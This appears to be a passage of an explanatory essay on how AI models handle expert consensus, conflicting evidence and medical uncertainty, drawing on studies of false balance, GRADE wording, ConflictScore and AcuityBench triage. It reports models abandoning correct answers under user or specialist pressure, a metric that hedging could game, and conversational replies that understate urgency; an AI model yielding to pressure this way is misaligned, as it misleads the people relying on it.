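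One way to judge whether experts still disagree about a question is to count how many of those who work on it hold each view. According to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, about 97% of publishing climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, but the public thinks the figure is only about 57–67%. One possible reason is that people who only appear to have relevant expertise speak out against the consensus. The 1995 Leipzig Declaration, which disputed the consensus, had 105 signatories. Many of them worked in fields unrelated to climate, and 12 denied having signed.

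Another way is to ask people who don't know which side a claim belongs to. *Economists and statisticians reject contrarian claims about the climate*, from Shaping Tomorrow's World, describes a blind test. Researchers collected typical claims about climate data from people who reject the consensus and rewrote them as claims about invented economic or population trends. The economists and statisticians who judged the disguised claims found them misleading and incompatible with the data.

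It also matters whether both sides rely on evidence. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review of how to communicate about the painkiller's safety, criticises some news coverage of the US president's warnings about the drug in September 2025. This coverage presented the warnings and scientists' rebuttals as two equally valid sides, although the dispute was between evidence and a political claim.

These checks can't prove that the majority is right. A field can also have settled some questions but not others. For example, climate scientists agree on what is causing global warming but can still disagree about how rainfall in a particular region will change.

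### Koehler's experiments on false balance

Weight-of-evidence reporting describes the competing views and tells the audience where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* cites earlier studies in which this approach reduced the harm from misleading newspaper articles. But Koehler (2016) found in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* that even exact figures on expert opinion may not fully correct the impression that opposing comments create.

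In the first set of experiments, Americans estimated the overall score, from 0 to 100, that a review website had given each of ten unnamed films. Critics had mostly praised five of the films and had been divided or lukewarm about the other five. Everyone saw how many reviews of each film were positive, mixed and negative. One group also read two excerpts for each film, one from the most positive review and one from the most negative, and knew that Koehler had chosen them this way.

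The opposing excerpts made the two kinds of film seem more alike. The effect was small when participants could skip the excerpts and larger when they had to rate each one before estimating the film's score. In the version with required ratings, the average gap between the praised films and the others was 35.1 points for people who saw only the counts and 30.5 points for people who also read the opposing excerpts. People who read the opposing excerpts also thought the critics agreed less, by about one standard deviation. A third group read two excerpts from typical reviews and thought the critics agreed more than people who saw only the counts did.

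Koehler then showed 402 Americans how a panel of leading economists had voted on one of four statements. About 90% of the panel agreed with the statements on a carbon tax and on surge pricing (charging more when demand is high), but it was divided about robots and the minimum wage. Everyone saw the percentages, and one group also read a comment from an economist on each side. People who read the comments perceived less agreement and were less likely to think that economists agreed enough about the carbon tax and surge pricing to guide government policy. *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*, an article about the research in the magazine Pacific Standard, reports that they were about one-third less likely to believe there was a consensus.

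These experiments measured what participants thought the experts believed, which may differ from what the participants themselves believed. But *Northwestern research finds 'bothsidesism' in journalism undermines science* (2022) reports that false balance can also lead people to doubt the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change.

Koehler suggests that people may not fully account for how a comment was selected, even when they know it represents a small minority, but the experiments did not test this explanation. In any case, a model that writes "97% of climate scientists agree" and then gives each side a paragraph could still mislead its readers. It would do better to explain the majority's reasons and then give a sentence or two to the minority view, its size and the main reply to it. The lone engineer in the bridge example deserved more space because they had relevant expertise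 and a reason the city could check.

### How models respond to doubters and specialists

If a user doubts established science, a model might offer false balance to please them. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested three small, older open models on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. The models gave 135,000 answers to users who sounded neutral, concerned or sceptical. Cheon measured how often the answers used phrases that asserted the consensus, hedged or presented both sides as equal.

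None of the models moved towards false balance. On climate change, Llama-3.1-8B used almost three times as much language asserting the consensus with strongly sceptical users as with neutral ones. The increase was smaller for Qwen2.5-7B, and Mistral-7B barely changed, perhaps only because it didn't detect the scepticism. Cheon trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The best classifiers were 100% accurate for Llama and Qwen but only 72% accurate for Mistral.

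The models were less reliable in other settings. When users were sceptical about vaccines, Llama rebutted myths less firmly. Over five turns of growing pressure about climate change, it rebutted myths more firmly but stated basic facts less firmly. These changes nearly cancelled out, so its average score did not show the decline. A model also should not assert the consensus more strongly just because a user is sceptical.

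Models are less likely to hold their position when users tell them what to conclude. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open models on 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, a government report. The models had to rate the confidence that each claim deserved, from low to very high, and their answers were scored as correct if they matched the report's rating. Some of the simulated users said that several researchers disagreed with that rating, and asked for one near the opposite end of the scale.

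The table shows how often four of the models gave the correct rating under this pressure. Each row adds to the information in the row above.

| Information given to the model | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 4.3% | 7.4% | 26.9% | 28.3% |
| Supporting evidence | 38.1% | 26.6% | 16.6% | 24.0% |
| Gaps in the research | 35.8% | 29.2% | 11.7% | 19.4% |
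| The authors' reasons for their rating | 58.6% | 56.5% | 47.3% | 49.6% |

Without pressure, Mistral-7B rated 52.9% of the claims correctly, even with no supporting information. The sceptics in Cheon's test had not changed its answers, but the users here almost always did, perhaps because they told it which rating to give.

Gemma and Llama did worse when given the supporting evidence, and worse still when also given the research gaps. Koneru and colleagues suggest that isolated statements of uncertainty leave more room for the user's interpretation. All four models did best when also given the authors' reasons, but those passages often included the rating itself, so the models could have copied it. The result still gives some reason to explain how much each doubt matters instead of just listing doubts.

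Models can also give too much weight to a specialist's opinion. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, asked models 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to contain the answer. They then told the model that another assistant disagreed, but gave no reasons for the disagreement. In some cases they also said that this assistant specialised in the subject.

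Changing answers improves accuracy only if the model corrects more errors than it introduces:

share of wrong answers changed ÷ share of right answers changed > number right at first ÷ number wrong at first

For example, a model that starts with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones must change its wrong answers at more than 9 times the rate it changes its right ones to end up with more right answers. If it changes 5% of its right answers, it loses 4.5 of them on average, so it must change more than 45% of its wrong answers.

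All five models in the main test fell short of this threshold when a specialist disagreed, and their accuracy dropped by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9% of its right answers when the other assistant was a specialist, compared with 10.0% when it was anonymous. In a smaller test of newer models, GPT-5.6-terra lost 8.8 points of accuracy and Grok-4.5 lost 4.8, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever changed its answer and lost none. In a further test where the specialist and the anonymous assistant gave identical arguments, the newer models still changed their answers 2.0 percentage points more often for the specialist, on average.

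Some loss of confidence would be reasonable if the specialist's opinion were independent. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a specialist is right 80% of the time. When they disagree, the probability that the model is right is:

(0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%

The model should then keep its answer, lower its confidence from 90% to 69%, and mention that the specialist disagrees. Tang and Lin's yes-or-no format didn't allow that response. When they told three models to change an answer only if the excerpt supported the change, the models abandoned 76 right answers, down from 171. The instruction helped less when the other assistant gave an argument.

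### Fringe science

A model's account of expert opinion also depends on which documents it uses. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, asked ChatGPT 5.1 eleven questions about gravitational waves and the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. Two physicists scored its answers between 6 and 10 out of 10. A customised version, set up to treat a small collection of fringe physics papers as authoritative, wrote just as fluently but scored close to zero.

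Collins and colleagues think the ordinary version usually agrees with mainstream scientists because their views dominate technical material on the internet. They argue that it lacks the experience scientists use to decide which work to ignore. In another test, they asked several models to write up a supposed discovery involving a neutron star ten times as massive as the Sun, although the physical limit is about 2.5 times. Only one or two of the models identified the problem.

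### ConflictScore

Many automatic fact-checkers count a claim as supported if any document supports it, even if others contradict it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) offers a measure of how well an answer handles such conflicting evidence.

First, a language model splits the answer into separate claims. It then compares each claim with each document and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it. A program then uses the labels to calculate two scores, and lower is better for both:

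ConflictScore-Count = number of claims with both supporting and contradicting documents ÷ total number of claims

ConflictScore-Ratio = average, over all claims, of [contradicting documents ÷ (supporting documents + contradicting documents)]

Suppose a model has read four trials of a migraine drug and its answer makes three claims.

| Claim | Trials that support it | Trials that contradict it | Conflict? | Ratio |
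|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug prevents migraines | 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.50 |
| It works within a week | 1 | 2 | Yes | 0.67 |
| It can cause nausea | 3 | 0 | No | 0 |

Two of the three claims have conflicting evidence, so the Count is 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67. The Ratio is (0.50 + 0.67 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.39. If the model rewrites the first claim as "The drug prevented migraines in two trials but not in the other two," each trial supports part of the claim and none contradicts it. The Count then falls to 0.33 and the Ratio to 0.22.

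In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a model claimed that IPv6, the newer standard for internet addresses, is not fundamentally more secure than IPv4. One document supported the claim and five contradicted it, so the Count was 1 and the Ratio was 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83.

ConflictBench tests whether a model can detect conflicts. It combines five existing datasets and has 2,293 claims with accompanying documents. The table shows Gemini 3.5 Flash's results.

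| Dataset | Source of the conflicts | Conflicts found | Claims without conflict correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContraQA | Passages altered to contradict the original | 90.6% | 100% |
| MacNoise-NQ | Passages altered to give a false answer | 88.3% | 96.2% |
| MacNoise-TQA | Passages altered to give a false answer | 94.0% | 93.7% |
| AmbigDocs | Ambiguous questions | 84.2% | 100% |
| ConflictingQA | Differing opinions on the web | 93.5% | 83.5% |
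| All | | 90.1% | 97.7% |

When Gemini reported a conflict, it was right 98.0% of the time. Liu and colleagues attributed 28 of the 50 errors they examined to mistakes in the datasets, so Gemini's real accuracy may be higher. It raised the most false alarms on ConflictingQA, the only one of the datasets built from genuine differences of opinion, but ConflictingQA had only 79 claims without a conflict.

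When sources conflict, a model still has to identify the kind of conflict. In an AmbigDocs example, documents give different populations for Cleveland, Wisconsin, because their figures come from different years. A reader needs to know the year of each figure rather than be told that the sources disagree.

Liu and colleagues then had three models each write 100 short reports from conflicting web pages, and varied how strongly the prompt asked for balance. The table shows the average Count.

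| Prompt | GPT-5.4-Mini | GPT-5.4-Nano | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a report | 0.513 | 0.527 | 0.539 |
| Hedge and consider all perspectives | 0.504 | 0.510 | 0.520 |
| Detailed rules for hedging and attribution | 0.502 | 0.512 | 0.558 |

The prompts barely changed the scores, and the detailed rules made Qwen's worse. The models may have kept taking sides, but the way ConflictScore splits answers could also be responsible. If it splits a report's balanced sentence about the four migraine trials into "two trials found that the drug works" and "two trials found that it does not", it may count the trials on one side as contradicting the claim about the other. The balanced sentence would then add two conflicts to the score. Liu and colleagues suspect that detailed instructions to attribute each view may have led to more such splits.

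### Whether hedging everything could game the score

An answer could get a perfect score by hedging everything. For example, almost any trial supports part of the claim "The drug may help some people but not others," so an answer containing only that claim would probably score a perfect 0 on both measures. A patient who read it would not learn how many trials there were, what they found or why they differed. The answer would score just as well if all four trials had found that the drug worked, because ConflictScore does not penalize unjustified doubt.

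When Liu and colleagues removed the rule that partial support counts as support, the accuracy of conflict detection on 100 ConflictBench examples changed only from 92% to 93%. This tested how well the labels matched the datasets, not whether a heavily hedged answer could still score well. Testers could make it harder to score well by hedging if they included questions on which the documents agree and marked down answers that express doubt on those questions.

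Like hedging, adding undisputed claims can improve the score without improving the answer. Adding seven to the original migraine answer would lower its Count from 0.67 to 0.20. A claim that every document contradicts gets the worst possible Ratio of 1, but it doesn't count as a conflict because no document supports it.

The Count can encourage false balance. If 97 papers support a claim and three contradict it, the claim counts as conflicting, just as it would if the papers were evenly split. A model could improve its score by giving the three papers undue prominence. The Ratio for that claim is only 0.03, which reflects the balance better, but it still gives a careful review and an unreliable web page equal weight. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ConflictScore does not account for the reliability of sources and suggest giving more weight to trustworthy ones.

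Even with these weaknesses, the method can help a model correct its answers. Liu and colleagues tested this on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to expose common misconceptions. Models answered using web pages, and when ConflictScore detected a conflict, they received the conflicting evidence and answered again. This raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when the model was simply told to watch for contradictions.

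On questions where ConflictScore found a conflict, Gemini initially gave 171 correct answers and 50 incorrect ones. After seeing the evidence, it changed 74% of its wrong answers and 2.9% of its right ones. By Tang and Lin's rule, Gemini would benefit only if the first rate was more than 3.4 times the second (171 ÷ 50), and it was about 25 times. The other three models also exceeded their thresholds. The tasks were different, but these models probably did better partly because they had specific evidence to re-examine, whereas Tang and Lin's models were mostly told only that someone disagreed.

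Some of the changes were still for the worse. One model had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. It changed its answer after several seemingly authoritative documents stated that it was also illegal to chew gum.

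## Advising patients when evidence is weak or doctors differ

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a widely used system in medicine for telling people how far to rely on research about a treatment. Groups that review medical research or write treatment guidelines use it to distinguish the size of a treatment's effect, the certainty of the evidence for it, and the strength of any recommendation.

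Everyday advice tends not to separate how strong the evidence is, how much a treatment helps and whether a patient should have it. Large trials might show conclusively that a drug shortens a cold by two hours, though few people would take it for that. A few flawed studies might suggest that another drug halves deaths from a disease. And doctors might know the benefits and harms of an operation precisely but not know whether a particular patient should have it.

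### How GRADE rates certainty

Reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome separately, so there can be good evidence that a drug relieves pain but poor evidence that it prolongs life. According to *Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence*, results from randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, start with a rating of "high". Observational studies start at "low", because patients who received a treatment in ordinary care may already have differed from those who didn't.

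*Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists five reasons for lowering a rating:

- Risk of bias, for example because patients knew which treatment they were getting.
- Imprecision, usually because the studies had too few patients.
- Inconsistency, when studies reach different results and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness, when the studies covered different patients, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question.
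- Publication bias, when studies with disappointing results probably stayed unpublished.

Reviewers can also raise a rating if the effect is very large, if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the remaining differences between the groups would have hidden an effect instead of creating one.

The earlier drug trial, with 20 patients and no comparison group, would get a poor rating.

Unlike the climate panel's scale, GRADE does not separately rate agreement among experts. It counts conflicting results as inconsistency, but its rating may not show when two groups of specialists interpret the same trial differently.

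The table gives the definition of each level from *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS* and shows how reviewers would word a moderate reduction in falls from some treatment X.

| Certainty | How the true effect compares with the estimate | Standard wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | Close to it | "X reduces falls" |
| Moderate | Probably close, but possibly very different | "X probably reduces falls" |
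| Low | May be very different | "X may reduce falls" |
| Very low | Likely to be very different | "The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of X on falls" |

The wording comes from *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020). The verb depends on the size of the effect and the qualifier on the certainty of the evidence, so a large effect with low certainty is written as "X may result in a large reduction in falls". When certainty is very low, reviewers can also state the direction of the effect, as in "X may reduce falls but the evidence is very uncertain".

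Reviewers need absolute numbers to judge the size of an effect. Santesso and colleagues give the example of a treatment that lowers the risk of hip fracture by 16%. If 20 in 1,000 people would otherwise break a hip in a year, the treatment prevents about 3 fractures per 1,000, which most people would call a small effect. If 200 in 1,000 would, it prevents 32, which many would call moderate or large.

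Reviewers judge the size of an effect by the best estimate alone, and the range around it affects only the certainty rating. Suppose the best estimate is that a treatment raises quality of life by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, with a range from −1.2 to 4.2, and patients would notice a change of 1 point. Because the best estimate is above 1, reviewers with low certainty would write "the treatment may increase quality of life". Santesso and colleagues defend this by arguing that the range covers only statistical error, whereas the certainty rating also covers flaws such as bias.

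A patient who read only that sentence would not learn that the treatment might lower quality of life. GRADE also lets authors report the estimate, the range and the certainty level separately, which is safer when a language model can write a second sentence.

### How people understand the standard wording

Santesso and colleagues tested the phrases in workshops and a survey of 110 people. Almost everyone who answered the question agreed that a statement should reflect both the size of an effect and the certainty of the evidence. They agreed less about words for weak evidence. For low-certainty evidence, 52% found "likely" unacceptable and 57% found "suggests" unacceptable, while some thought "appears" sounded supernatural. The researchers still kept "suggests" in the final list as an alternative to "may", which some respondents had criticised because it could mean "may or may not". They also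 changed "we are uncertain" to "the evidence is very uncertain", because readers might have misunderstood who or what was uncertain.

Most of the respondents were specialists in reviewing evidence or writing guidelines, so the survey does not show whether patients understand the phrases. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (2025) reports two randomised trials that tested this with the public. Adults in the United States and Norway who did not regularly wear glasses read a summary of a study on whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. Some summaries described the certainty of the evidence in GRADE's wording, some in plainer language, and some not at all. The table shows how many people in each group of 71 to 99 correctly understood how sure they could be about the benefit.

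| Description of certainty | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 42% |
| GRADE wording | 33% | 42% |
| Plainer wording | 37% | 53% |

Plainer wording also roughly doubled the odds that people correctly judged whether enough was known to be sure about the effects. The result for GRADE wording was inconclusive. Even with plainer wording, most of the Americans and nearly half of the Norwegians misjudged how sure they could be about the benefit.

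The trials also tested a margin of error. Asked to choose from four statements, between 21% and 36% of the people who saw a margin chose the one that matched it, compared with at most 4% of those who did not see one. The margin influenced people's answers, but most who saw it still chose a wrong statement.

Plain-language versions of recommendations have also improved understanding only slightly. Schunemann (2023) summarised three online trials with 997 adults, parents and young people. About 45% of answers were fully correct with the usual format, and plain-language versions raised this by about 5%. *A multimethods randomized trial found that plain language versions improved adults understanding* (Sayfi, Charide and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial with adults.

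A reader might not take "may" as a sign of low certainty, so a model that uses the word can also explain the uncertainty: "This treatment may reduce falls. The studies were small and poorly run, so it could also make no difference."

### Why a conditional recommendation leaves the choice to the patient

Guideline writers turn evidence into recommendations in a separate step. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) advises them to make a strong recommendation when a treatment's benefits clearly outweigh its harms and burdens, and a conditional (or "weak") one when the balance is less clear. Nearly everyone in the patient's situation would want a strongly recommended treatment. *World Allergy Organization-McMaster University Guidelines for Allergic Disease Prevention (GLAD-P)* explains that when the recommendation is conditional, most people would want the treatment but many would not.

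High certainty does not guarantee a strong recommendation. Suppose large trials leave no doubt that a drug prevents 10 strokes and causes 15 serious bleeds for every 1,000 people who take it. Whether the drug is worth taking depends on how much worse a patient considers a stroke than a bleed:

take the drug if 10 × (badness of a stroke ÷ badness of a bleed) > 15

Someone who thinks a stroke is three times as bad should take it, because 30 is more than 15, but someone who thinks the two are equally bad should refuse it. The cut-off is 1.5, and patients can't learn from another trial which side of it they are on.

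Now suppose the studies are weak and the drug might prevent anywhere from 2 to 30 strokes. The patient who considers a stroke three times as bad as a bleed can no longer work out what to do, because the left-hand side could be anything from 6 to 90. Guideline writers would probably make a conditional recommendation here too, because, according to Guyatt, low certainty leads to one in all but special circumstances.

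"Conditional" can therefore mean that patients want different things, that the evidence is poor, or both. A model should say which reason applies, because waiting for a better trial can help only when the evidence is poor.

*A guide for health professionals to interpret and use recommendations in guidelines* makes a similar distinction. When a recommendation is strong, a doctor need not review all the evidence with each patient, but a weak one usually requires doctor and patient to look at the evidence and decide together. Guyatt also wants guideline writers to state the values behind a recommendation, such as an assumption that patients care much more about avoiding a stroke than a bleed. A patient who disagrees can then see that the recommendation assumes values they don't hold.

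### Han's taxonomy of medical uncertainty

GRADE deals with evidence about treatments, but patients are also uncertain about other things. *Varieties of Uncertainty in Health Care* (2011), by the physician Paul Han and his colleagues William Klein and Neeraj Arora, classifies uncertainty more broadly, by its source, the issue it concerns and who has it.

The scheme lists three sources of uncertainty. The first is probability, meaning that the future depends partly on chance. The second is unknown probability, which Han and his colleagues, like decision theorists, call "ambiguity". The third is complexity, which arises when so many causes or possible outcomes interact that the situation is hard to grasp.

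Patients may be uncertain about scientific, practical or personal issues. A man with early prostate cancer may have scientific questions, such as whether the tumour will spread and whether surgery would prevent that. He may also have practical questions, such as which surgeon to see and who will pay, and personal ones, such as whether he could live with an untreated cancer and what side effects would do to his marriage. A chatbot that gave him an accurate survival rate would help only with the scientific questions.

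It also matters whether the doctor shares the patient's uncertainty, because a doctor who knows the answer can simply explain it.

*Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013), a guide to risk communication that Han also worked on, reviews how patients react to uncertainty. In a few studies, showing people a range around a risk estimate barely changed how large they thought the risk was, but it made them worry more. The effect varied with how optimistic people were and whether they saw the range as text or as a picture. Outside health care, many experiments have found that unknown probabilities make people more pessimistic and more inclined to avoid deciding.

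Most of those experiments used hypothetical choices. When Trevena and colleagues wrote, nobody had tested how stating either kind of uncertainty affected real medical decisions. The experiments' findings give a doctor or a model reason to follow a statement of uncertainty with something the patient can do about it.

### Noticing conflicting advice and tolerating it

Someone may notice that experts contradict each other without minding much. Simonovic, Taber and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence that perceptions of and tolerance for medical ambiguity are distinct constructs*, examined this with a 2014 survey of 3,433 American adults. (They use "ambiguity" for conflicting or insufficient information.)

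About 75% of the respondents agreed that there were so many recommendations about preventing cancer that it was hard to know which to follow. But 61% said they would be willing to try a medical test or treatment even if experts had conflicting opinions about it. There was almost no correlation between the two answers (0.01), although Simonovic and colleagues had expected people who noticed more conflict to be less tolerant of it.

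The two answers were also related to different attitudes and experiences, and none of the 15 in the analysis was significantly related to both. People who noticed more conflict were more likely to think that little could be done to prevent cancer and to say they would rather not know their own chance of getting it. They were also less confident about looking after their health. People who were less willing to try a disputed treatment trusted cancer information from doctors less, and were less likely to have looked for health information or taken part in medical research. They also worried less about cancer, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

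The survey measured each trait with a single question, one about preventing cancer and the other about trying a test or treatment. Someone might be relaxed about contradictory diet advice and still refuse a disputed operation. Either the reliance on single questions or the difference in subject could have hidden a modest relationship. An earlier study of people having their genomes sequenced used a fuller questionnaire about tolerance and found a weak correlation of 0.12.

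Even so, a model shouldn't assume it knows how a user feels about conflicting advice just because they have or haven't noticed the conflict. A user who complains that doctors keep changing their minds may be willing to try a disputed treatment once someone has explained the advice. Another may have agreed to a treatment only because nobody told them that doctors disagree about it. The model can describe the disagreement briefly and ask whether it changes what the user wants to do.

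### Graded exercise for ME/CFS

ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome) is a long-term illness in which physical or mental effort can worsen symptoms. Graded exercise therapy raises a patient's activity in fixed steps. It was once based on the theory that patients stay ill partly because they have lost fitness.

*ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) describes how guidelines came to conflict. NICE, which issues treatment guidelines for England, reversed its position in 2021 and now rules out graded exercise. IQWiG, a German institute that assesses medical evidence, was more favourable to such treatments. It reported a short-term benefit from cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment. According to Chen's system, it also found low-certainty evidence that structured activity helps some patients for a short time. Both bodies examined the PACE trial, a large British trial published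 in 2011, but appraised it differently.

A chatbot that searches for relevant passages may find only one of these documents, or quote both without detecting that they disagree. Chen therefore built ARCagent around a register of known conflicts. The register records each guideline's position on graded exercise, cognitive behavioural therapy, diagnostic criteria and the name of the disease.

When someone asks a question, the program checks it against lists of phrases associated with each conflict. For example, "Can I exercise with ME/CFS?" triggers the entry on graded exercise. The program then favours passages from the guidelines involved and compares their positions. If the positions differ, it instructs the language model to report each one with its source; otherwise, it tells the model that there is a consensus. For questions unrelated to any listed conflict, it ranks the disputed passages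 lower, so that someone who asks how to pace their activity doesn't get an account of the PACE dispute. An editor can update the register of conflicts as guidelines change without retraining the model, but the program will miss any conflict that nobody has listed.

A small language model counted the required points in each answer across 1,200 test questions. The table shows three versions of the same underlying model.

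| System | Questions about guideline conflicts | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 alone | 87.6% | 91.1% |
| With an ordinary search of the guidelines | 86.2% | 89.3% |
| Full ARCagent | 92.5% | 95.3% |

Adding an ordinary search made the answers slightly worse, which supports the idea that a model needs to know how its sources conflict. But the full system also ranked passages differently in other ways, so the register may not explain all of the improvement. ARCagent's advantage disappeared when three medical graduate students rated a sample of 50 question-and-answer pairs, giving it 93.6% and Grok-4.20 alone 94.1%.

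Chen illustrates the benefit with the question "Is graded exercise therapy still recommended for ME/CFS?" and says that Grok-4.20 on its own failed to mention NICE's position. But the printed answer correctly includes NICE's position that the therapy is not recommended. It omits the German assessment.

A poor answer to a patient's version of this question might be:

"The evidence on exercise for ME/CFS is mixed, and experts disagree. Some people find that gradually increasing their activity helps, while others feel worse. I suggest talking to a healthcare professional before starting any exercise programme."

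All of this is defensible, but it gives the patient no idea who disagrees, about what, or which side has more support. It also makes graded exercise sound like a reasonable thing to try. A better answer would be:

"For ME/CFS, UK guidelines advise against graded exercise, a plan that raises your activity in fixed steps, because it can make symptoms worse. American and British guidance favours pacing, which means staying within the energy you have. But a German institute that looked at the same large trial thought structured activity may help some people for a short time, though it rated that evidence as weak. If you are already on a graded programme and feel worse after activity, I'd suggest not moving on to the next step and telling whoever is supervising it."

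In this answer, the model puts the advice first and gives the German view two sentences, which acknowledges a real disagreement without creating false balance. It uses "may" for low-certainty evidence and then says that the evidence is weak, because many readers wouldn't infer that from "may" alone. The advice could still be wrong for someone who has only assumed that they have ME/CFS. If they are tired for another reason, exercise might help, so the model should also ask whether a doctor has made the diagnosis.

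### AcuityBench

Doctors also disagree about individual patients, including how soon someone needs to be seen. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can judge that urgency, using 914 descriptions of medical problems from online forums, messages to doctors, written case studies and HealthBench, the test whose physician graders disagreed most when context was missing. The possible answers were to monitor the problem at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

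The original source already supplied a suitable label for 247 cases. Twenty emergency physicians rated the others, with five judging each case independently. They largely agreed on 450 cases, but on 217 their agreement was barely better than chance (0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Linzmayer and colleagues call these cases "ambiguous", although unclear wording is only one possible cause of the disagreement.

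The researchers first tested 12 models, which newer ones have since overtaken, on 527 cases with a single clear answer. In one test, each model chose directly from the four levels. In the other, it replied as it would in a conversation, and another model judged how urgent the reply made the problem sound. The table shows how often four of the models overstated or understated the urgency.

| Model | Too urgent, direct choice | Too urgent, conversation | Not urgent enough, direct choice | Not urgent enough, conversation |
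|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 7.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.2% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 6.8% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 2.5% | 15.4% | 35.7% |

All 12 models understated urgency more often in conversation. When a model's two answers differed, the one given in conversation was less urgent 91% of the time on average. In emergencies, a common mistake was to start with mild advice, such as calling a doctor, and only later list the signs that call for an emergency visit. The same gentle tone was often right for minor problems, where it spared people unnecessary visits.

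Some of these errors may come from the model that judged the replies, because how urgent a reply sounds is partly subjective. Its ratings matched those of two human raters about 75–84% of the time, but the humans matched each other only 73%  of the time.

The results suggest that a model can correctly identify how urgent a problem is and still obscure the message with qualifications. It can avoid this by stating its uncertainty separately from its advice. For someone with sudden chest pain, it might write: "Call an ambulance now. This could be a strained muscle, but nobody can rule out a heart attack without tests." The advice is firm even though the diagnosis is uncertain, just as a GRADE recommendation can be strong when the evidence is imperfect.

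Linzmayer and colleagues asked each model for five answers on each of the 217 disputed cases and compared the spread of those answers with the spread of the doctors' judgments. No model came close to matching the doctors, and the models' answers were generally more concentrated. One measure is how many levels, on average, a model's answers would have to move to match the doctors' distribution. Suppose 40% of doctors would see a patient within weeks, 40% within 48 hours and 20% immediately. A model that always said "within 48 hours" would need to move 40% of its answers down one level and 20% up one level, which gives a distance of 0.6. The tested models' average distances were larger, from 0.82 to 0.96.

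This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because asking one model five times is more like asking one doctor five times than asking five doctors. A single doctor might also give the same answer each time. A consistent answer does harm if the patient takes it to mean that other doctors would agree. To prevent that, a model can give its recommendation and add that doctors might reasonably differ.

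GPT-5.4 did better at explaining disagreements than at settling them. Linzmayer and colleagues showed it the doctors' ratings for each disputed case and asked it to identify the main point of disagreement and choose a level. It changed its original answer in 70 of the 217 cases. In the 165 cases where one rating was more common than any other, it chose a different rating 77 times.

A physician then reviewed 20 of the hardest cases and rated GPT-5.4's account of the uncertainty 4.75 out of 5 on average. No score was below 4, even though the physician agreed with the level GPT-5.4 chose in only 10 cases. The physician agreed with the original panel's middle rating in only 6.

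The review involved one physician, and GPT-5.4 had seen how the panel was divided, which a model talking to a patient would not have seen. The result is still encouraging, because a good account of the uncertainty can be useful even when the final choice is debatable. If a model explains that the urgency depends on whether a headache came on within seconds or over several hours, the patient can often say which it was.

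### Script concordance tests

Medical schools use script concordance tests to assess judgment in cases where experts differ. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a new piece of information. The test-taker rates how far the new information should change the assessment, from −2 (much less likely or appropriate) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely or appropriate).

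There is no single right answer. A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions, and each answer earns credit according to how many of them chose it:

credit = number of doctors who gave this answer ÷ number who gave the most common answer

Suppose the question is whether a woman with chest pain has a blood clot in her lung, and the new information is that she has just taken a long flight. If six of ten doctors say +1, three say +2 and one says 0, then +1 gets full credit, +2 gets half, 0 gets one sixth and the negative answers get none.

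McCoy, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning*, gave such tests to several leading models of the time. The models often did as well as medical students or better, but fell short of senior trainees and experienced doctors. They also chose the extreme answers, −2 and +2, too often, treating modest clues as nearly decisive. This fault differs from overconfidence in a final diagnosis, because a model could begin with a sensible estimate and still alarm or reassure a patient too much each time a new test result arrived.

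The scoring gives full marks to a model that always picks the panel's most common answer, even if it never mentions disagreement. In the example of the long flight, such a model wouldn't have to tell the patient that four of the ten doctors had answered differently.

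## Advising clients when the law is unsettled

American tax advisers, like reviewers who use GRADE, have standard phrases for telling people how far to rely on a conclusion. A tax opinion is an adviser's written view on whether a client can treat something in a particular way on a tax return, such as leaving a payment out of taxable income. The adviser rates the strength of that position, and the rating can determine whether the client pays a penalty if the position is wrong.

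### The ladder of tax opinions

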